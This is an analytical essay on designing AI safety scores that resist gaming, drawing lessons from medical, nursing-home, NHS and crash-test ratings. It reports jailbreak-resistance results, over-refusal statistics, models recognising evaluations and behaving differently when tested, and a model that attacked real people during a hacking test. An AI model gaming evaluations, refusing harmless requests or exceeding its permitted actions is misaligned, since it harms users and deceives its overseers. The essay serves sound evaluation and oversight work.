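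A model that repeats fewer misconceptions on a test like TruthfulQA is safer in that respect. But a developer can raise the score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work, and then advertise the increase as progress on safety. A headline safety score made largely of such tests would in effect rank models by capability.

Later results show that resistance to jailbreaks also depends partly on model size. In TELUS Digital's tests, models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed to resist attacks 86% of the time, and large models failed at a fraction of that rate. Maple and colleagues found that disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points among three smaller models, but by an average of 7.57 points across all eight models tested. If that average weights each model equally, the five larger models showed no rise on average, though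 with so few models that could easily change.

However, safeguards still differ enormously among the most capable models, so a test of safeguards measures something that capability alone doesn't explain. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no general jailbreak found for less than about $14,000. Costs differed more than a hundredfold across the models, which would put the cheapest jailbreak at under $140.

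#### How much the choice of test matters

The usual tests are narrower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 81% tested only for risks researchers already understood, using prompts fixed in advance. Only 34% listed the risks they left out. The main result was a simple pass rate in 79% of the benchmarks, and only 17% distinguished between more and less severe harm.

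The review also shows why a pass rate can mislead even when it is accurate. Its researchers took an older model's refusal rates for four kinds of harmful request and multiplied the share it failed to refuse by how common such requests were in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula. (The review prints different figures for violence and sexual content, but they don't follow from its own numbers.)

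| Type of request | Refused in testing | Share of real requests | Harmful requests not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content are only 13 points apart, but sexual content is expected to produce about 800 times as many failures. Ranking the two by total harm might reverse their order again, because one bad answer to a suicidal person may do more harm than thousands of obscene stories.

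Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get unsafe responses. Across all eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, the rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for disguised ones. Plain requests about child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction rarely produced unsafe responses, but disguised ones did so more often. An earlier MLCommons test, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, gave 39 systems one grade for ordinary use and another for resistance to jailbreaks. The second grade was lower for 35 of them, including five that fell from Good to Poor.

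Attacks lower some models' results much more than others', so a buyer can't rely on the ordinary score to compare products. Cisco, the networking company, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. For eight of them, the attacks' success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two methods. Two models did more than 54 points worse in longer conversations, while three Amazon models did better. Turning on one model's reasoning mode, so that it worked through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of conversational attacks by about 45 points. A regulator who tested that model with reasoning on would learn little about its safety for customers who left it off. Such findings help Cisco and TELUS Digital advertise the AI services they sell, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

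Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found a similar weakness in tests that ask each question once. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the related questions. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these models are more reliable in everyday use than that average suggests.

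Kelly and colleagues tested counting, reading images and following instructions, not safety. But the same arithmetic applies to safety, where occasional failures matter more because someone who wants a harmful answer needs to get it only once. If a model gives a violating response to 1% of attempts, a test that asks each question once would score it 99% safe. Yet a person who tries 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one violating response, assuming each attempt is independent.

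### Models that recognize a test

Hospitals couldn't tell which patients would receive the survey, so to get good answers they had to treat everyone well. But an AI model responds directly to the examiner and can often detect that a request is probably artificial.

This is now common among the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated, and the figure comes from long tasks designed to show how a model behaves, not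 from short questions like those in AILuminate.

Evaluation awareness can make a safety score misleading even without any intent to deceive. Developers train models partly on artificial exercises that reward careful behavior, and a model may come to associate that behavior with features the exercises share. If real requests lack those features, the model may handle them less carefully.

The size of the error depends on more than how often a model recognizes a test. Let p be the share of test cases in which the model thinks it is being tested, and q the share of real conversations in which it thinks so. Let t be its violation rate when it thinks so and r its violation rate when it doesn't. If the test requests are otherwise just like real ones, then

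measured rate − real rate = (p − q) × (t − r).

Suppose a model recognizes 96% of tests as tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests. Suppose also that its violation rate is 1% when it thinks it is being tested and 3% when it doesn't. The test would show a violation rate of 1.08%, but the rate among real users would be 2.8%, so the score would make the model look more than twice as safe as it is. If the model behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested, the two rates would match, however often it recognized the tests.

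Testers can't easily correct for this because they see so little of the behavior they need to measure. The model would take the situation to be real in only about 40 of 1,000 test responses. If it broke the standard in 3% of such cases, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no violations among those 40.

Anthropic publishes some evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a check in which investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioral audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without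 that information, the difference between t and r in the equation is unknown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Models also sometimes mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

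A model like that behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested, so test results could overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence, even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. The July incident supports their recommendation, because the people involved were real and the model's mistake about that didn't protect them.

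Newer models behaved better in the same setting. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic, the developer, and AISI, the government's testers, disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. A regulator who had only the score would have even less evidence for judging whether the improvement was real.

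### Where testing led to better safeguards

Some improvements in safety results are hard to dismiss. When the UK government announced AISI's first report on AI trends, it said that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers were experts looking for new weaknesses, so there was no fixed list of questions for a developer to prepare for. They eventually got around the safety rules of every model they tested.

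AISI's testing probably contributed to that. The UK government says AISI shares its findings with the companies and works with them to strengthen their safeguards. But this is evidence for expert testing more than for published scores. Most of the useful information went privately to developers, who could fix the particular weaknesses AISI found, and no company's sales depended on the number of hours.

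Over-refusal is a better example of public measurement preceding a real change. After Röttger and colleagues published Llama 2's poor results in *XSTest*, Meta said in its 2024 documentation for Llama 3 that the new model was significantly less likely to refuse harmless requests. The improvement can't be credited to *XSTest* alone, because users had been mocking Llama 2's refusals for months, which gave Meta a commercial reason to fix them. But the test let developers check whether a fix had worked, and it included 200 unsafe prompts alongside the safe ones, so a model that answered everything would have done badly on that part.

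FAR.AI's leaderboard should provide clearer evidence. It rated two models from large companies, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as far cheaper to jailbreak than their rivals, and their developers now have a public number to improve. If their next models cost thousands of dollars to jailbreak with attacks that FAR.AI hadn't used before, that will be good evidence that the ranking made them safer. If only the old attacks become more expensive, the developers will have fitted their models to the test.

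## Which design features reduce distortion, and which carry over to AI

How a regulator designs a safety score partly determines whether developers respond by fitting their models to the test. Governments and insurers have scored nursing homes, surgeons, ambulance services and cars for decades, and researchers have learned a good deal about which designs people can get around. An AI regulator could borrow from those schemes, and from how medicine repaired pain scoring, but only where the problems are alike.

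| | Pain scoring | AI safety score | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the number? | The patient | An outside tester or the developer | No. Hospitals could influence patients' answers but couldn't give them |
| Can the scored party act on it directly? | Only partly. More opioids did little for hospitals' survey scores | Yes, by retraining the model or adding a filter | No. The AI score is easier to move |
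| How soon does harm show? | Oversedation within hours, addiction after months or years | A needless refusal at once, help with a weapon perhaps only after a disaster | Yes. The worst harm is slow to appear in both |
| Who profits from the distorted response? | Drug companies, and to a small extent hospitals | The developer, through sales or permission to sell | Partly. No outside industry earns money from refusals |
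| Is there a paired measure? | None in the 2001 standards or the survey | Yes, over-refusal tests | No. AI regulators start with an advantage |

Most of the differences between pain scores and AI safety scores make the AI score easier to distort. A hospital had to wait weeks for a patient's survey answers, but a developer can retrain a model, test it the same day and keep whatever raised the score. The main difference that makes an AI score harder to distort is commercial. Purdue earned money from every extra OxyContin prescription and spent heavily to encourage more, but no company has a similar interest in making chatbots refuse.

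Hospitals had so little control over their pain scores that more useful precedents come from fields where the people or organizations being scored supplied the data, chose the cases or knew the test in advance.

### Who takes the measurement

Medicare rates American nursing homes from one to five stars. The rating depends mainly on inspections, with adjustments for staffing and a group of quality measures. The homes themselves report some of the data for those measures, including how many residents had a fall that caused a major injury.

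In September 2025 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether nursing homes had reported falls that put their Medicare residents in hospital. The main finding is the title of its report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were also the least likely to report a fall. A family that picked a home for its low fall rate may therefore have picked one that was bad at reporting falls or hid them deliberately.

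An estimated 6% to 12% of the nursing homes in research described by Brookings, a think tank, had probably inflated their ratings. Inspection results predicted complaints about a home to independent third parties, but the overall ratings, which homes could inflate, did not.

Inspections have a different weakness, because homes behave better while the inspectors are there. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll records to study how homes acted around inspections. On the peak day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, mostly to hospitals that sent them back within two weeks. Nearly all of this stopped as soon as the inspectors left.

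The inspection ratings were still useful for comparing homes. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one, which largely removes the problem that different homes attract different patients. They estimate that a stay in a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. But the ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in homes' effects on mortality.

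An AI model that behaves better when it recognizes a test presents a regulator with the same problem. Suppose two models have real violation rates of 2% and 4%, and both halve them during tests. They score 1% and 2%, so a buyer who only wants the safer model still picks correctly. But if the regulator passes any model that scores 2% or lower, both pass, even though the second model's real rate is 4%. If the second model is also better at recognizing tests and cuts its rate to a quarter, both score 1%, and the buyer can no longer tell which is safer. Consistent with this, Chen and Dillender found that ratings predicted survival better among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection.

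A regulator can at least avoid the simpler mistake made with nursing homes by not letting developers report their own results. It can also have testers use the public product through ordinary accounts, so they test the version customers get.

### Which cases count

In December 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from coronary bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with figures for both hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because hospitals that take sicker patients lose more of them. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things the state's database doesn't record, and can improve the published figure by declining anyone who is sicker than the records suggest. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the published death rates had led them to accept only healthier patients.

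Early studies of New York's report cards found that fewer bypass patients died after publication began. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that this was because surgeons were operating on healthier people. To keep surgeons' choice of patients from skewing the results, they studied all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not those patients had surgery, and compared the trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

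The report cards shifted surgery from sicker patients to healthier ones, who gained little from it. Among the sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against an overall rate of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, against 5.5%. Yet when Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had, they also found that deaths, the measure the report cards published, fell by about one percentage point.

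This is stronger evidence for Campbell's law than anything in the pain episode, because the researchers could compare states with and without report cards. But it covers only the first few years, and Dranove and colleagues caution that the long-run effects could be better. Even in those early years the report cards did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them.

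Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who has the illness, so that turning away a patient no longer removes that patient from the figures. California and Wisconsin had report cards of roughly this kind. The researchers found no robust evidence that hospitals in those states avoided sicker patients, but they doubted that these cruder report cards had much effect at all.

Developers can't turn away difficult test prompts, because the tester writes them, but a model can refuse to answer. Refusing a difficult request keeps it out of the violation rate, much as declining to operate on a difficult patient keeps that patient out of the death rate. The equivalent fix is to count every request, including those the model refuses, and to count the refusal of a harmless request as a failure.

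The selection problem could return in full if a regulator scored developers on harm among real users. A chatbot that many suicidal people use will be involved in more deaths than one that mostly writes spreadsheets, even if it handles suicidal users better. Unless the score was adjusted for who the users are, the easiest way for a developer to improve it would be to stop serving the people who most need careful answers.

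### Pass marks and continuous scales

The nearest precedent for a headline safety score may be the star ratings that England introduced for its public health service in 2001. Each organization got a single rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. A poor rating was publicly embarrassing and could get a manager fired. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror".

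Star ratings quickly improved reported performance in England. Since 1996 the government had wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. After the target began to count heavily towards star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service got close to 70%. The target had done little until the government attached consequences to it. By March 2003 England also reported almost no patients waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

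Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, leaving a suspicious spike just below the limit. Services also disagreed widely about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some left them in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96% of emergency patients seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been.

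Other departments met their targets by neglecting patients the targets didn't cover. One major hospital cut waiting times for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. The overall stars would not have revealed this kind of failure, and a study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its care.

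The same target can produce both gaming and real benefit, however. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studied the four-hour limit by looking at how patients' waiting times bunched below it. It found that the limit shortened visits by 21 minutes for affected patients, led doctors to admit and treat more people, and reduced mortality by 14%. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports a smaller relative effect over a longer period. Deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7% among affected patients, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. But Graham Cookson's study, described in OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, found that waiting-time targets worsened other measures such as readmissions.

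The four-hour limit on emergency department waits probably helped patients despite the gaming, because long waits are themselves dangerous. A hospital that really shortened waits was helping patients, even if its only motive was to meet the target. A violation rate on artificial prompts is a less direct measure of the harm people care about, so an AI regulator can't assume that improving it would bring a similar benefit.

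The spike at eight minutes is a reason to prefer a continuous scale. Under a pass mark, cutting a response from 20 minutes to 9 did nothing for an ambulance service's score, while cutting one from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50 seconds turned a fail into a pass. Scoring services on their average response time would have rewarded both improvements, but it would also have let them offset slow rural responses with fast urban ones. Even under the pass mark, some services allegedly moved depots from the country to the towns. Continuous scales remove the bunching, but people can still be tempted to improve their scores by concentrating on the easiest cases.

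Safety rules for AI can combine a minimum score on each serious hazard with publication of the percentage scored. The minimums stop a developer from making up for a poor score on one hazard with a good score on another, and publishing the percentages gives it some reason to improve beyond the minimum.

A regulator that set each developer's next pass mark from that developer's last result would also give developers a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood describe this "ratchet effect" in the Soviet economy, where planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%. AILuminate mostly avoids the problem by basing its reference on small, fairly open models, whose scores the leading commercial developers can't easily hold down.

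### Tests that nobody can prepare for

Volkswagen could cheat on the official emissions test because the test followed a fixed laboratory routine that the engine's software could recognize. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in two Volkswagen diesels, drove them on ordinary roads and found nitrogen-oxide emissions many times the legal limit. The European Union later added road tests with varying routes and conditions to its approval procedure.

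Crash testing has a much better record. IIHS, an American institute funded by car insurers, crashes cars and rates them from good to poor. Its studies of real accidents have found that drivers of cars rated good are considerably less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The insurers pay for many of the injuries, so they want the ratings to be accurate. A car body also can't detect that it is being tested, so a manufacturer has to make it stronger for it to survive the test, and it stays stronger after the car is sold.

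Even here, manufacturers protected what the test covered. One IIHS test crashed the front corner of the car on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports what happened when IIHS crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings on that test. Only one did well enough for a good rating, and at least one did badly enough for a poor one. No one had cheated, since IIHS had never claimed that the ratings covered the passenger.

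Two other IIHS tests avoided this gap. For roof strength, Mays reports in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, the institute picks the driver's or passenger's side at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both. In a different frontal test that hits a larger part of the car, IIHS checked two vehicles on the passenger's side and both did well. An IIHS engineer explained to Just Auto that many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the same test on the other side. No other organization ran the test that the SUVs failed, so manufacturers had less reason to make both sides equally strong.

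A regulator could imitate the roof test by choosing hazards at random. Suppose testers examined three of 12 hazards in depth each quarter, with a new random draw each time. A developer couldn't know which hazards to prepare for, and if it neglected one, there would be a 68% chance that testers examined it within a year (the chance of missing it in all four draws is (3/4)^4, or 32%). Several testers with different methods would have a similar effect, as the different countries did for car makers.

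In response to the objection that secret tests are unfair, Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterward, as a lottery can publish its rules without revealing the winning numbers. They compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. For AI, testers would have to write new prompts each time, because a developer could train on the old ones once they were public.

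However, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did and a car body cannot. Selecting fresh prompts at random stops a developer from learning the answers but doesn't prevent this detection, so testers also need to make their prompts look like ordinary use.

### How medicine repaired pain scoring

The Joint Commission kept pain measurement but, from January 2018, required hospitals to measure more things. Under its *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017), staff still have to screen patients for pain on admission and in the emergency department, but a numeric rating is no longer enough. They also have to check whether the patient is getting better at ordinary activities, such as taking a deep breath, turning over in bed or walking. Hospitals must offer some treatment other than drugs, set realistic goals with patients, and monitor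 whether opioids are being used safely.

Opioid monitoring is the paired measure that the 2001 standards lacked. The new standards' examples of what to monitor include breathing problems, the dose and length of prescriptions, and use of naloxone. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, so a hospital would need more of it if it oversedated its patients. The Joint Commission reports that hospitals it visited had significantly reduced harm from opioids after they began tracking naloxone. It had chosen these hospitals for their good practice, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

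Some doctors welcomed the change of goal. In Relias Media's *Revised Standards on Pain Assessment and Management Reflect Concerns About Opioid Epidemic* (2018), Mark Rosenberg, an emergency physician in New Jersey who had advised the Joint Commission on the standards, says he used to give large doses of opioids for fairly minor conditions because he "wanted to get [the patient] to zero pain". He now talks to patients about getting back to daily activities, and sends some home with a few pills and instructions to throw them away if they don't need them within three days. Michael Hooten, a pain specialist at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that referring patients for other treatment doesn't help if their insurance won't pay for it.

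The best evidence that a pain score can be made safe comes from a randomized trial of 1,921 patients at 19 British cancer centers (Fallon, Walker and colleagues, 2018, *Pain Management in Cancer Center Inpatients*). Ten centers, chosen at random, began to record a pain rating from 0 to 10 along with the vital signs, much as American hospitals had done. But when a patient's rating was 3 or more, staff asked about the type of pain and possible side effects, and the answers determined which treatment instructions they followed. An hour after giving an opioid, staff checked the pain and side effects.

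The share of patients whose worst pain fell by at least two points rose from 47.7% to 54.1% in those ten centers and fell from 50.6% to 46.4% in the other nine. The two changes differed by 10.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 21 points. Patients did not get higher doses of opioids or suffer more side effects. A later analysis of the same trial, in *Cancer pain assessment and management*, found that opioids cost £17.90 per patient in the ten centers and £25.80 in the other nine, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

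The Florida cancer hospital had also tied treatment to a rating, and reports of oversedation doubled. The British centers tied treatment to both the rating and a check for side effects, and saw no such increase. This is good evidence for paired measures. The trial shows that doctors can use a number safely, but no British center's income or reputation depended on its scores, so it doesn't show that doctors would keep doing so if someone paid them to improve the number.

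#### What Medicare did instead

Medicare took the opposite course and measured less over time. Its old patient survey asked how often staff controlled patients' pain. In January 2018, Medicare replaced this with questions about how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A hospital could get a perfect score on the new questions without relieving patients' pain. Cindy Steinberg of the U.S. Pain Foundation, which represents patients, objected that the change judged hospitals on talking with patients about treatment "rather than actually treating their pain".

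Congress then removed the new questions too. A 2018 law on the opioid crisis barred Medicare from publishing patients' answers from 2018 or 2019, according to HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018). Training slides from HCAHPS (2019) show that the same law required the survey to be cut from 32 questions to 29 for patients discharged from October 2019. PRC, a patient-survey company, reported that Medicare also strongly recommended that hospitals not add their own pain questions. The Joint Commission deleted the patient's right to pain management from its standards, according to the trade magazine OR Manager (2019).

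The general turn against opioids did harm some patients in pain. In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of reports of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among patients whose doctors had stopped their opioids suddenly or cut the dose too fast. But these were mostly people taking opioids long term, and new prescribing guidelines, state laws and fear of prosecution all affected their doctors. Nobody has shown that the change to the hospital survey harmed patients.

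If hospitals were neglecting pain again, that would now be difficult to show, because the patient survey no longer includes the pain questions. Medicare had first stopped basing payments on the scores but kept publishing them, which removed the incentive without losing the information. An AI regulator that finds its score is doing damage should likewise stop attaching consequences to the score before it stops collecting it.

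### Two models with the same violation rate

Two hypothetical versions of a model both give violating responses to 1% of harmful requests, but version A refuses 2% of harmless requests and version B refuses 15%. The table compares them under three scoring rules. The thresholds in the last row are invented, except for the ceiling on refusals, which matches China's.

| Scoring rule | Version A | Version B | Result |
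|---|---|---|---|
| Single score: 100 minus the violation rate | 99 | 99 | Tie |
| Paired measure, averaged: the mean of 99 and the share of harmless requests answered | 98.5 | 92 | A is ahead |
| Separate thresholds: at most 2% violations and at most 5% over-refusals | Pass | Fail | Only A can be sold |

Under the single score, the developer has no reason to prefer A and will probably submit whichever version was cheaper to make. The developer can also raise B's score by making B less useful. If refusing 25% of harmless requests cut B's violation rate to 0.5%, B would score 99.5 and beat A.

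Averaging the two measures puts the versions in the right order but creates a new way to game the score. A third version that answered every harmless request and 2% of harmful ones would score 99, half a point above A, despite giving twice as many dangerous answers, because the average counts a needless refusal as heavily as a dangerous answer. Printing the two figures side by side is better, and still shows that A is as good as B on one and far better on the other.

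A developer can still game a pair of figures if the harmless test questions don't cover everything that users ask. Suppose the questions resemble 40% of users' harmless requests, and B's developer trains it to refuse only 2% of that kind, while it still refuses 15% of the rest. The published refusal rate falls to 2%, but the real rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15%, or 9.8%. The developer could also replace refusals with vague, useless replies, so testers would have to judge whether the model had helped.

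With thresholds, A's developer can let the model's violation rate rise from 1% to nearly 2% and still pass more often than not. B's developer can pass without matching A. Unless the regulator uses a large test and records every attempt, B only has to get close enough to 5% to pass by luck on one of several attempts.

In this example, the best arrangement is to require both thresholds and publish both percentages. B then can't be sold in its current form, and buyers can see when A gets worse.

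### Counting incidents, and deciding when to stop

Tests measure what a model does with prompts that someone wrote. Incident tracking counts harm in real use, and it can detect problems far too rare for a test to catch. If a model does something seriously dangerous once per million conversations, a product with ten million conversations a day would have about ten such incidents daily.

Getting anyone to report incidents is difficult. Nursing homes left falls out of their reports, which suggests that AI developers would underreport incidents if they counted their own and lost sales for each one. The inspector general could find the missing falls because hospitals had kept their own records of the injuries. An AI regulator would similarly need reports from people with no stake in the score, such as users, hospitals and companies that had been hacked. It should also punish concealing an incident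 much more heavily than the incident itself.

Employees are another source of information. Bevan and Hood cite research on American and Australian nursing-home inspections, which found that inspectors almost always get a useful tip from staff during a visit. They think a visit might also have exposed the problem at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, because the staff were distressed about the deaths. Statistics alone might have missed the problem. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could get similar tips if the law protects the people who talk to them.

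The pain episode also suggests that a regulator should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a score. The Joint Commission was slow to fix its standards, and Medicare stopped paying for pain scores based on hardly any research. Neither had said beforehand what evidence would count as failure. Bevan and Hood, like Goodhart, warn that officials who want a target to succeed may ignore gaming.

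A rule for AI might compare models' scores on the official test with their scores on a second test that uses new, unpublished prompts. If models did much better on the official test two rounds in a row, the regulator would have to suspend any penalties that depended on the score while it repaired the test. Luck would seldom trigger the rule, because with 12,000 prompts in each test and a true violation rate of 1% on both, the official result would almost never be half a percentage point better by chance. The rule would miss a model that recognized both tests, so it should also apply if scores improved for several years while serious incidents did not decline.

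### How well each feature transfers

In order of how well the evidence supports using them for AI, from strongest to weakest, the features are:

1. Independent measurement of the product that customers use. Self-reported figures misled the public about both nursing homes and English hospitals, and Meta's special version of Llama 4 shows that AI developers have similar opportunities.
2. A paired measure for over-refusal. This is the only feature here with support from a randomized trial, even if nothing was at stake for the hospitals, and researchers already know how to measure needless refusals.
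3. Unpredictable tests. The car evidence is clear and fresh prompts are easy to write, but a model that recognizes tests in general can still behave differently in them.
4. Separate minimum marks with published percentages. England's targets show how strongly a minimum can change behavior. The advantage of adding a continuous scale is mostly a matter of reasoning, since no one has compared the two in the same service.
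5. Incident tracking. It comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but AI has few outside records like the ones that exposed the missing falls.
6. Adjustment for hard cases. Surgery shows how much damage selection can do. But a tester who gives every model the same prompts and counts refusals has already dealt with most of it, and there is no tested way to adjust AI incident figures for the kinds of people who use each product.
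7. A withdrawal rule fixed in advance. None of the scoring programs described here seems to have had one, so the argument for it rests on how slowly, or on how little evidence, they changed course without it.
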